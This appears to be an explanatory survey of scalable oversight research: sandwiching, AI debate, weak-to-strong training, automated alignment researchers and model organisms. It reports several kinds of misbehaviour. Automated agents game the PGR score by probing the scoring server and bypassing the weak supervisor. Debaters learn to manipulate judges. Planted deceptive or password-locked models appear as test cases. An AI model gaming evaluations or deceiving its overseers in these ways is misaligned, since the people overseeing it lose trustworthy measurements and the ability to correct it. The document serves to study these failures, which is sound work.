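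Even as a measure of preference, the leaderboard has limits. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented among its users, and that one set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that votes don't fit the assumption that each model has a single score, since comparisons between near-copies are more decisive than their scores predict. Voters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studies this using models that stayed the same for months, so a harsher verdict on one suggests that the voters have changed.

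Arena has begun to measure things that votes may miss. In October 2026, it added rankings for whether models take actions that nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A language model is now the judge for some of Arena's measures of AI agents. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that simple rules for spotting failed commands had flagged correct commands and missed hidden errors, so a model now examines the purpose and outcome of each command. A user who sees only an agent's final message could not make that check, but the model's verdicts need to be compared with those of people who have time to inspect the commands.

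## Sandwiching: non-experts oversee a model while experts hold the answers

Researchers could count the misled raters' mistakes because they had answers that the raters did not. Sandwiching uses the same arrangement to test oversight methods, on tasks that a model can do better than non-experts but worse than experts.

### Three levels of ability

Cotra suggested first fine-tuning the model on demonstrations and feedback from the experts, which shows how well it can perform. Researchers would then look for a process that lets the non-experts get the same performance from the model. For example, people who cannot program might train a model to write short functions, or people who barely know French might train one to translate into it. Cotra expected the non-experts to need help, such as models that explain technical terms, or a way to split one problem among many people.

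In the comments on her post, Cotra agreed with a reader that training should use no expert data at all. A method that relied on such data would be useless in the target setting, where no experts exist.

One commenter doubted that sandwiching would produce a quick solution, because people have faced the same problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law depends on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. The commenter would still expect an owner with legal training to get a much better contract than one without it.

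Another commenter mentioned an easy way to produce non-experts, by giving people who could do the task too little time or withholding some of the facts from them. Most of the later experiments did this.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two multiple-choice test sets. MMLU contains exam questions from school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY contains questions about long passages, and participants had at most five minutes for each question. The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters. For QuALITY, it received the passage at the start of each conversation. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation if they suspected a mistake. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

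| Who answered | MMLU (% correct) | QuALITY (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Participants alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
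| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants scored 18 points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY with the assistant than alone. They also beat the model's best method by about 10 points, which is just outside the margin of error for 100 questions. Assistance closed 55 per cent of the gap between unaided participants and experts on MMLU, and 63 per cent on QuALITY. The expert score for MMLU is itself a stand-in, an estimate of what a committee of experts would score.

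On MMLU, the model did no better than the average participant when asked directly, and its best method scored about the same as four participants who pooled their answers. Participants using the model did better than either alone because they learned where it was weak. They mostly trusted its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option in a separate conversation to check whether the model contradicted itself.

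### What the experiment left out

In Cotra's proposal, non-experts train the model, but participants in this experiment could only chat with it. Bowman and colleagues argue that success without training is almost as informative, because developers could later train the model on the answers participants reached with its help. The experiment used an answer key instead of live experts, which limited it to questions with one clear answer and excluded the fuzzy tasks for which Cotra had designed sandwiching.

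Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. In the target setting, nobody could give them the answers, and they would have to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to trust. They seem to have learned little from the feedback, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 points from the first half of the questions to the second. But it did let them discover which ways of questioning the model worked.

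The researchers excluded one of the five participants in each group. Working alone, these two scored 84 per cent on MMLU and 89 per cent on QuALITY, well above the model, so they did not count as non-experts. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to observe cases where assistance does not help. They do not think chatting with a model would be enough to oversee more capable systems.

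### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Most later experiments tested debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The premise is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), quotations from a passage helped judges answer questions about it, but adding arguments did not. Writers who had read the QuALITY passages argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, and picked quotations to support it. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the passage. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, judges scored 68.0 per cent with the passage alone, 73.3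 per cent with the quotations added, and 71.7 per cent with both quotations and arguments. The same order held for the other questions.

The arguments in that study included no rebuttals. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments, extended the time limit to five minutes and kept only the better half of 32 judges. Judges who saw only the quotations were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant.

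Debate did better when the judge could not see the passage at all. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates and needed less information to decide. When skilled human debaters replaced AI ones, judges' accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies.

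Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a similar contrast with language models in both roles. Making debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. But as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains in a review of this work, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The approval rates from the discussion of human raters show why. If judges accept a share s of a consultant's correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then:

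accuracy = ½ × s + ½ × (1 − f)

If a more persuasive consultant raises s from 80 to 90 per cent and f from 40 to 60 per cent, accuracy falls from 70 to 65 per cent. In a debate, the side defending the wrong answer also becomes more persuasive, but so does its opponent.

A method can therefore beat consultancy without being better than no help at all. According to *Confirmation bias*, Sudhir and colleagues criticized consultancy as a benchmark in 2025 and proposed measuring how strongly an oversight method rewards an AI system for telling the truth instead of deceiving the judge. This incentive matters if developers use debate for training, because the system will learn whatever the method rewards.

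Another question is how much of debate's advantage comes from the exchange and how much from hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters through self-play, in which a model practises against itself. They also included a double consultancy, in which the judge gets a separate case for each answer.

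| Format | Easy questions (% correct) | Hard questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Double consultancy | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, nearly all of that gain came from hearing both sides. On hard ones, the exchange between debaters may have added almost 4 points. But a second turn of debate did not change judges' accuracy.

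### A missing text and a missing skill

The judge in a hidden-text experiment lacks only the story's text and may be just as able as the debaters, who can supply the crucial part by quoting it. An overseer of a more capable system might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning, and a quotation would not fix that. Hidden-text experiments therefore raise a concern about construct validity, because the gap they create between judge and debaters may differ from the one that oversight methods need to bridge.

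Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models as judges and adding tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), who review this research in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. They also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

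The different baselines help explain this. A judge who has not seen the story can do little better than guess, so almost any information helps. Judges who can see the whole problem may already do fairly well, and a persuasive argument for the wrong answer can then make their answers less accurate.

The experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows a similar contrast. On QuALITY, participants asked the assistant for quotations and checked them in the story. On MMLU, they sometimes accepted confident false claims because they had no way to check them. Assistance reduced calibration error, the average gap between how confident people are and how often they are right, from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY but raised it from 6 to 12 on MMLU. The pooled MMLU answer was wrong on about 16 of the 84 questions where it had the highest possible confidence. This contrast is only suggestive, since the two tasks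 differ in other ways too, but it fits the view that help is safer when people lack a text than when they lack knowledge.

### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have moved away from hidden stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, and each group gained about 7 points. When a consultant disagreed with a judge's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent. The fall was largest among judges with mainstream views, from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent.

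Carro and colleagues used little-known topics such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules). They recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about their topic. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

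These percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges. The improvement is statistically significant, but guessing would score 50 per cent, and with so few judges, 57.6 per cent is not clearly better. The consultancy group also started 10 points higher, so it had fewer wrong answers to correct. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, when the researchers combined several judges' votes and weighted them by confidence. Letting judges discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy further.

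This experiment is closer to a real difference in ability, since nobody withheld a document from the judges. But the judges' disadvantage was still mostly a lack of facts. It takes no special skill to understand that supersonic airliners once carried passengers, whereas a flaw in a long proof may remain hard to see even after a debater points it out.

### Replacing the non-experts with models

Human studies usually take weeks to set up, and a participant can spend tens of minutes on one hard question. Researchers can try a new method in hours if a weak model takes the non-expert's place. They also have more tasks to choose from, because a task only has to be too hard for the weak model.

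The main difficulty with having a small chatbot oversee a larger version of itself is that the two have no conflicting goals. If the larger one is more able, the smaller one should ask it for the answer and accept it, so the experiment doesn't test oversight. Researchers can create a conflict by telling one debater to defend a wrong answer, but that limits them to adversarial methods such as debate. They also get no practice working with people or dealing with the ways a model's goals might differ from a person's.

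Carro and colleagues ran their debates with both human and model judges, and the results differed. Five commercial models scored between 85 and 93 per cent before reading any debate, so they had much less room to improve than people did. After a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although that fall was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

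The researchers also tried to imitate mistaken people by instructing models to hold a false belief. After the debate, the share of questions these models answered correctly fell from 13 to 8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 4 to 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A method that fails with one model as the judge might still work with people, and a method that succeeds with models still needs to be tested with people.

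### An assistant that is not trying to deceive

One objection to sandwiching is that the mistakes of today's assistants aren't deliberate. Participants in the first experiment could expose an error by restarting the conversation and asking again, but a deceptive model could give the same false answer every time.

Debate partly answers this objection, because one side must always argue for a falsehood. Bowman and colleagues point out that even a helpful model assigned that side will behave like a capable misaligned one. But the researchers decide which debater argues for the falsehood, and the judge knows that one of them is doing so, whereas an overseer of a deceptive model would have no warning that it was arguing for something false.

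How well the defence works also depends on which tricks the debaters use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026; a different team from the Liu and colleagues who trained reasoning judges) had AI debaters argue about who was guilty in detective stories that the judges had not read. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Across 369 judges, these tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48 per cent of the time, while the other judges chose it 63 per cent of the time.

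The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way. The figure therefore covers only tricks selected for effectiveness and does not measure how often debaters would discover such tricks on their own. The researchers also report that judges were more accurate when the truthful side spoke first (63 per cent compared with 41). But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the difference may reflect how hard each mystery was.

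Some evidence suggests that training can lead debaters to exploit judges without being told to. In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, cited by Carro and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge.

In the most serious version of the objection, a model behaves well throughout training because it knows it is being trained, then causes harm once it is free to. Cotra was very uncertain whether sandwiching would help with this. She replied that milder forms of treachery would probably appear first, giving researchers something to study, and that much of the risk from AI comes from more ordinary failures. Her reply depends on researchers being able to detect the milder forms, and a sandwiching experiment can detect them only if the model's deception produces wrong answers to the test questions.

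### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reject a flawed solution without finding the error. Suppose a method leads judges to reject 80 of 100 flawed solutions, 50 because they found the actual error and 30 because they objected to something harmless, such as clumsy wording. If a later model makes the same errors in polished prose, the judges may reject only 50. The first experiment would not have shown this, because it scored only the verdicts.

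*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the difference. It provides five datasets of long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Each solution comes with either an expert's confirmation that it is correct or a note of where it goes wrong. The model or person being tested decides whether a solution is flawed and then identifies the error.

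One part of the collection contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a computer program but misdescribe its faults. A test that scores only verdicts would count them all as successes. The annotations could also help explain why debate gets less reliable on harder questions. Judges might make more random mistakes, or misleading arguments might start to win. The second would be worse, because training would then reward dishonest debaters.

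Even this setup relies partly on stand-ins. A Claude model judges whether the error a test subject describes matches the expert's description. For two of the datasets, the "expert baseline" for finding errors comes from OpenAI's o3 model, which located the first error after seeing both the correct and the flawed solution.

### When models pass the experts

Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model, and they are losing that lead on its original tasks. The best models have reached 90 per cent on MMLU, the score once estimated for experts. When a model that accurate disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. Carro and colleagues used questions that were meant to be unfamiliar to the public, but commercial models answered most of them correctly without help. Researchers can keep restoring the experts' lead with harder questions, as long as they can find experts who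 answer them reliably.

In a few fields, the truth does not depend on experts. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not recognize as good. The result of the game still shows whether the moves worked. She considered Go a poor test of alignment because that result is already an adequate training signal.

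Mathematics offers something similar on much harder problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. No expert already had the answer to compare it with. A proof checker can fill that gap by testing whether each step follows from the previous ones, even if no person could have found the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much easier than solving the problem.

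Researchers could use this to run a sandwiching experiment above the level of any expert. Non-experts would read an ordinary written proof, question an AI assistant about it or follow a debate about it, and decide whether the proof is sound. Researchers would hide the checker's verdict on a formal version until the end. The non-experts would see the whole proof and lack only the skill to assess it, a gap in skill that hidden-text experiments do not reproduce.

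The method would not extend easily to other subjects. Liu and colleagues note that evaluating scientific explanations and new hypotheses often takes judgment beyond checking a final answer. They add that an incomplete automatic checker may accept work that fails at the intended task. For example, a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in a situation the tests don't cover.

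## Weak models in place of human overseers

In most sandwiching experiments, people question a model or judge its arguments, but nobody trains the model on their verdicts. Burns and colleagues did train on the overseer's verdicts, using a small language model as the overseer to avoid the cost of human labels. They wanted to know whether a more capable model trained on flawed labels copies the flaws or does better than its overseer.

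### How the experiment works

Researchers first fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for some task. The supervisor then labels new examples, making mistakes as it goes, and a large model, the student, trains on those labels. Finally, a second copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its score serves as the ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores on a test set with correct labels:

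PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.6. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with the supervisor's labels as it would have with correct ones.

Burns and colleagues had reason to expect more than imitation, because a large model has already learned a great deal in pretraining and the labels may only have to indicate which task it should do. For instance, a model that can write complicated code can probably also tell whether the code does what the user asked.

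PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. In the example above, an error of one point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 62 instead of 80, the same error would change it by 0.5. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports values of 15.4 and −13.2. A student that beats its supervisor by 1.23 points gets a PGR of 15.4 if the ceiling is 0.08 points above the supervisor.

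The ceiling is not a true maximum either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports results for students trained in 180 combinations of models and tasks. On average the supervisors scored 79.2 per cent, the students 82.5 and the ceiling models 86.3, which gives a PGR of 0.46. But the supervisors were sometimes right where the ceiling models were wrong, and the students answered 42 per cent of those questions correctly. A model that correctly answered every question that either the supervisor or the ceiling model got right would score 89.2 per cent, and using that score as the ceiling lowers the PGR to 0.33.

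### Results by task

Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | With larger students | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, such as sentiment and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rose | Rewarding the student for confidence |
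| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to about 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Fell | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stayed low | Extra fine-tuning on the text of the responses |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case. But the gain varied greatly and was smallest on the preference task, the one closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

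The best remedy also depended on the task, so testing only one kind of task would have pointed to the wrong method for another. On the language datasets, one remedy was to add a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak label. This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it slightly hurt smaller students. Using intermediate models helped with chess but made little difference on the language datasets and none on the preference task.

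Some of these scores also benefited from correct labels that a developer would lack in the target setting. The researchers checked their methods against those labels many times during development, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language datasets and 0.05 on the preference task, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

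### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their set-up may be easier than the real problem. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing, so they could easily learn to reproduce their human supervisors' mistakes. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. In a test with artificial errors, students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate. If human errors are easier to imitate than small models' errors, PGR with human supervisors could be lower than the experiments suggest.

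Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Similarity could plausibly reduce the gain, because a supervisor cannot correct a mistake that it also makes, but the correlation doesn't prove that it does. They also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Experiments that pair two very different models may therefore be a poor guide to cases where supervisor and student make the same mistakes.

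The other difference, mentioned earlier as a concern about external validity, is that the students' pretraining data already included human-level work. For example, one of the language datasets consists of simple science questions, and the pretraining data almost certainly contains similar questions with answers. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of language-model checkpoints, copies saved at different points in training, and found that students begin to outperform their supervisors abruptly, and only after enough pretraining. This confirms that the effect depends on pretraining, but it leaves open whether the student needs general knowledge or examples of the task itself.

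Burns and colleagues have some evidence that a student model can outperform its weak supervisor without having seen labeled examples in pretraining. They took image models pretrained without labels and trained them on the labels produced by AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier from 2012. The students did considerably better than AlexNet. But people are good at recognizing objects in photographs, so the test provides little evidence about abilities beyond the human level.

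One check the researchers proposed is to have third-grade children supervise the strongest available models and see whether the results are similar. This would replace the small model's mistakes with human ones, but it would not solve the problem that pretraining data contains plenty of work by people more able than third-graders.

### Other models and other data

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters supervised Llama 3 with 8 billion on 25 datasets, most of them from the original study. On four datasets every model was almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. On the other 21, the student beat its supervisor.

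Attempts to increase the gain mostly failed. The team trained a fresh student on the first student's labels, changed the training objective in three ways, and used the student's internal activations to correct or remove doubtful labels. Only the confidence term showed any promise. It did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This is consistent with the original result, since Burns and colleagues also saw little benefit from the term at these model sizes. A developer working with small models would therefore have had little reason to adopt a method that worked very well on large ones.

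EleutherAI concluded that results vary so much between tasks and model sizes that anyone using weak supervision needs to check the outcome with something more reliable than the weak supervisor. For superhuman models, the check would have to be more reliable than unaided human judgment.

In both studies, the student's training and test examples came from the same dataset. Le and colleagues used different datasets for training and testing. They trained student reward models on weak labels from one of three datasets about helpfulness, or one of three about harmlessness, and tested them on the other two in the same category. The supervisors had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the students had 8 billion.

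Students' gains on the dataset they learned from did not reliably predict their gains on others. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the original dataset but by only 0.52 on another. The student with the PGR of 15.4 showed slightly negative transfer to a second harmlessness dataset. Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces generally useful features of the large model with ones specific to the dataset. Penalizing such changes raised the gain in one transfer test from 0.6 to 4.4 points. Even with the penalty, one student did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on a new dataset.

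### Nine agents and a PGR of 0.97

PGR gives every method a single score that a computer can calculate, so AI agents can search for better methods without human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this search to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The models' task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

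Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

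The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get a PGR for each submission. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The best of many scores on the same questions will be partly due to luck, so the PGR of 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new chat data.

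The researchers then took two of the agents' best ideas to tasks that the agents had not used in their search. One was to decide whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and the other was to do the same for computer programs. They could adjust each method's settings but not its components. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the results:

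| Method | PGR in mathematics | PGR in coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best on chat | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method kept its advantage on both tasks. In coding it recovered only half as much of the gap as in mathematics, but still twice as much as the best human-tuned method. The second method did worse in coding than the supervisor alone. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the judgments the large model makes before any training, which were much less accurate for programs than for mathematics. These initial judgments were accurate enough for the method to work on the chat data, but not on the coding data.

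### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

According to the technical report, the method that the researchers tested in production had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The method that reached 0.97 apparently was never tested in production. Anthropic's summary nonetheless describes the tested method as the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's news report *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says that the winning method's effect vanished in production.

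The method they did test tries to correct the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. It first measures how strongly the untrained large model prefers one response to the other, using several differently worded prompts. It then uses this measurement and the supervisor's confidence to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong. It trains the student on the corrected labels, then uses the student's predictions to correct them again.

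On the production data, Claude Sonnet 4's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, by having the model answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They think the result is probably a failure of this first attempt rather than a basic limit. More broadly, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets used in the search, and work elsewhere only if those features recur.

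Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment cannot separate them. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so the result doesn't show that the method fails because of scale. The gain is also reported in points rather than as a PGR, so it can't be compared directly with 0.78. The test does show that a high PGR on small models was not enough to predict a measurable benefit in production.

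An earlier Anthropic experiment with a related method had more success. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure that has a model label examples and searches for a set of labels that are consistent and help to predict one another. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average the assistant scored about as well as one trained on production-quality human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and code. So drawing on what a model has already learned can work at production scale, at least with this method.

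Such methods have their own weakness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of getting correct answers to a task from a model without labels for that task. One was contrast-consistent search, which searches a model's activations for a direction that gives a statement and its negation confident, opposite scores. One of the Claude agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts with the same technique.

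Canavan and colleagues asked models to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. Some prompts mentioned that a professor favored one answer, which the researchers had picked at random. With these prompts, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. In another test, the models judged whether political statements were factually correct, but with nearly every method the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The study did not include weak-to-strong training, but it identifies a way real data may differ from standard test sets, where nothing stands out to the model more than the truth does. If something else stands out more in real data, nobody would notice the failure without correct labels.

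### How the agents gamed the score

Some of the agents' high scores had nothing to do with weak supervision. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. In the coding task, agents wrote their own tests, ran the programs on them, and judged the programs by the results. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model, then used the fact that some models' programs were correct more often than others'.

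Agents also exploited the scoring server. An agent could submit the same predictions twice with one answer changed and learn from the higher PGR which answer was correct. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. One agent trained the same method many times with different random seeds, kept the model that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next generation.

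Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around 10 in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks, so they do not explain the 0.97.

These tricks are a problem of construct validity. PGR is supposed to measure how much a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor, but running a program to see if it works can raise PGR just as much without using the supervisor at all. Each task had a second test set from a different source or of greater difficulty, but this usual safeguard did not help much. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the second set because it contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore recommend testing on entirely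 new datasets and having the agents work on several at once.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Anthropic followed this advice in a second study in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to avoid ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The study did not use weak supervisors. Public benchmarks stood in for the truth, and the score was the share of the distance from the untrained model's result to a perfect one:

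share closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

For each failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks. The researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one benchmark. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract answers one at a time as before. According to Anthropic, their methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the distance, depending on the failure.

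The researchers also tested these gains on one benchmark per failure that they had hidden from the agents, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some of the hidden benchmarks were similar to the visible ones. The one for power seeking was a set of unseen games from the same collection. The one for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is reading, was less similar and required the model to use tools.

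Petri provided a stronger check. In this tool, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns, and a judge model scores the result. The agents' methods improved the Petri scores for almost every failure and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those used in the search. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

All of these tests are automated, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the Petri audits. Chen and colleagues describe the tests as proxies for how a model would behave in use. The methods also lowered scores for following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. The study's capability check was too coarse to catch this, because it rejected a method only if a score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points.

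A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent had run the same method again, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported as best.

The study also included a production model. Claude Sonnet 5, the less capable of the two, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 per cent of the distance to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This is a much better result than the April test on Claude Sonnet 4, but it is weaker evidence of transfer, because the agent optimized the Petri score directly and the 65 per cent is the best of many attempts on that same measure. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement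 lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

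## Model organisms: models built with a known flaw

Benchmarks like those in the second Anthropic study can reveal only misbehaviour that someone thought to test for, so a model with some other flaw can still score well. Model organisms avoid this problem because their builders know what there is to find or remove. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) used planted behaviours as an answer key to score AI agents that search other models for flaws.

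The answer key lists only the flaws that the researchers planted. The original model may already have had other flaws, and an investigator who correctly reports one of those gets no credit.

### The 2023 proposal

Researchers were worried about deceptive AI systems but had none to experiment on, so *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, proposed building one piece by piece. Researchers would first demonstrate each component separately, such as deception, a goal that conflicts with the developer's, or a model's awareness that it is in training. They would start with as much help as the model needed, for instance an explicit instruction to deceive, and then reduce the help to see whether the behaviour still appeared. The amount of help needed would roughly indicate how far away the problem was in practice.

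In one suggested experiment, researchers label every prompt as either training or deployment. The prompt tells the model to say that it hates the user, while training rewards it for being helpful and harmless. After training, researchers change the label to deployment and check whether the hostility appears. In a later version, they would train the instruction into the model instead of putting it in the prompt.

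A planted flaw may work differently inside a model from one that arises on its own, so Hubinger and colleagues recommended planting flaws in many ways and looking for conclusions that hold for all of them.

### Three types of model organism

In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward sorts these models by what researchers want from them.

| Type | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
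|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | A model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password | That a safety method fails on a hard case | How such a flaw would arise |
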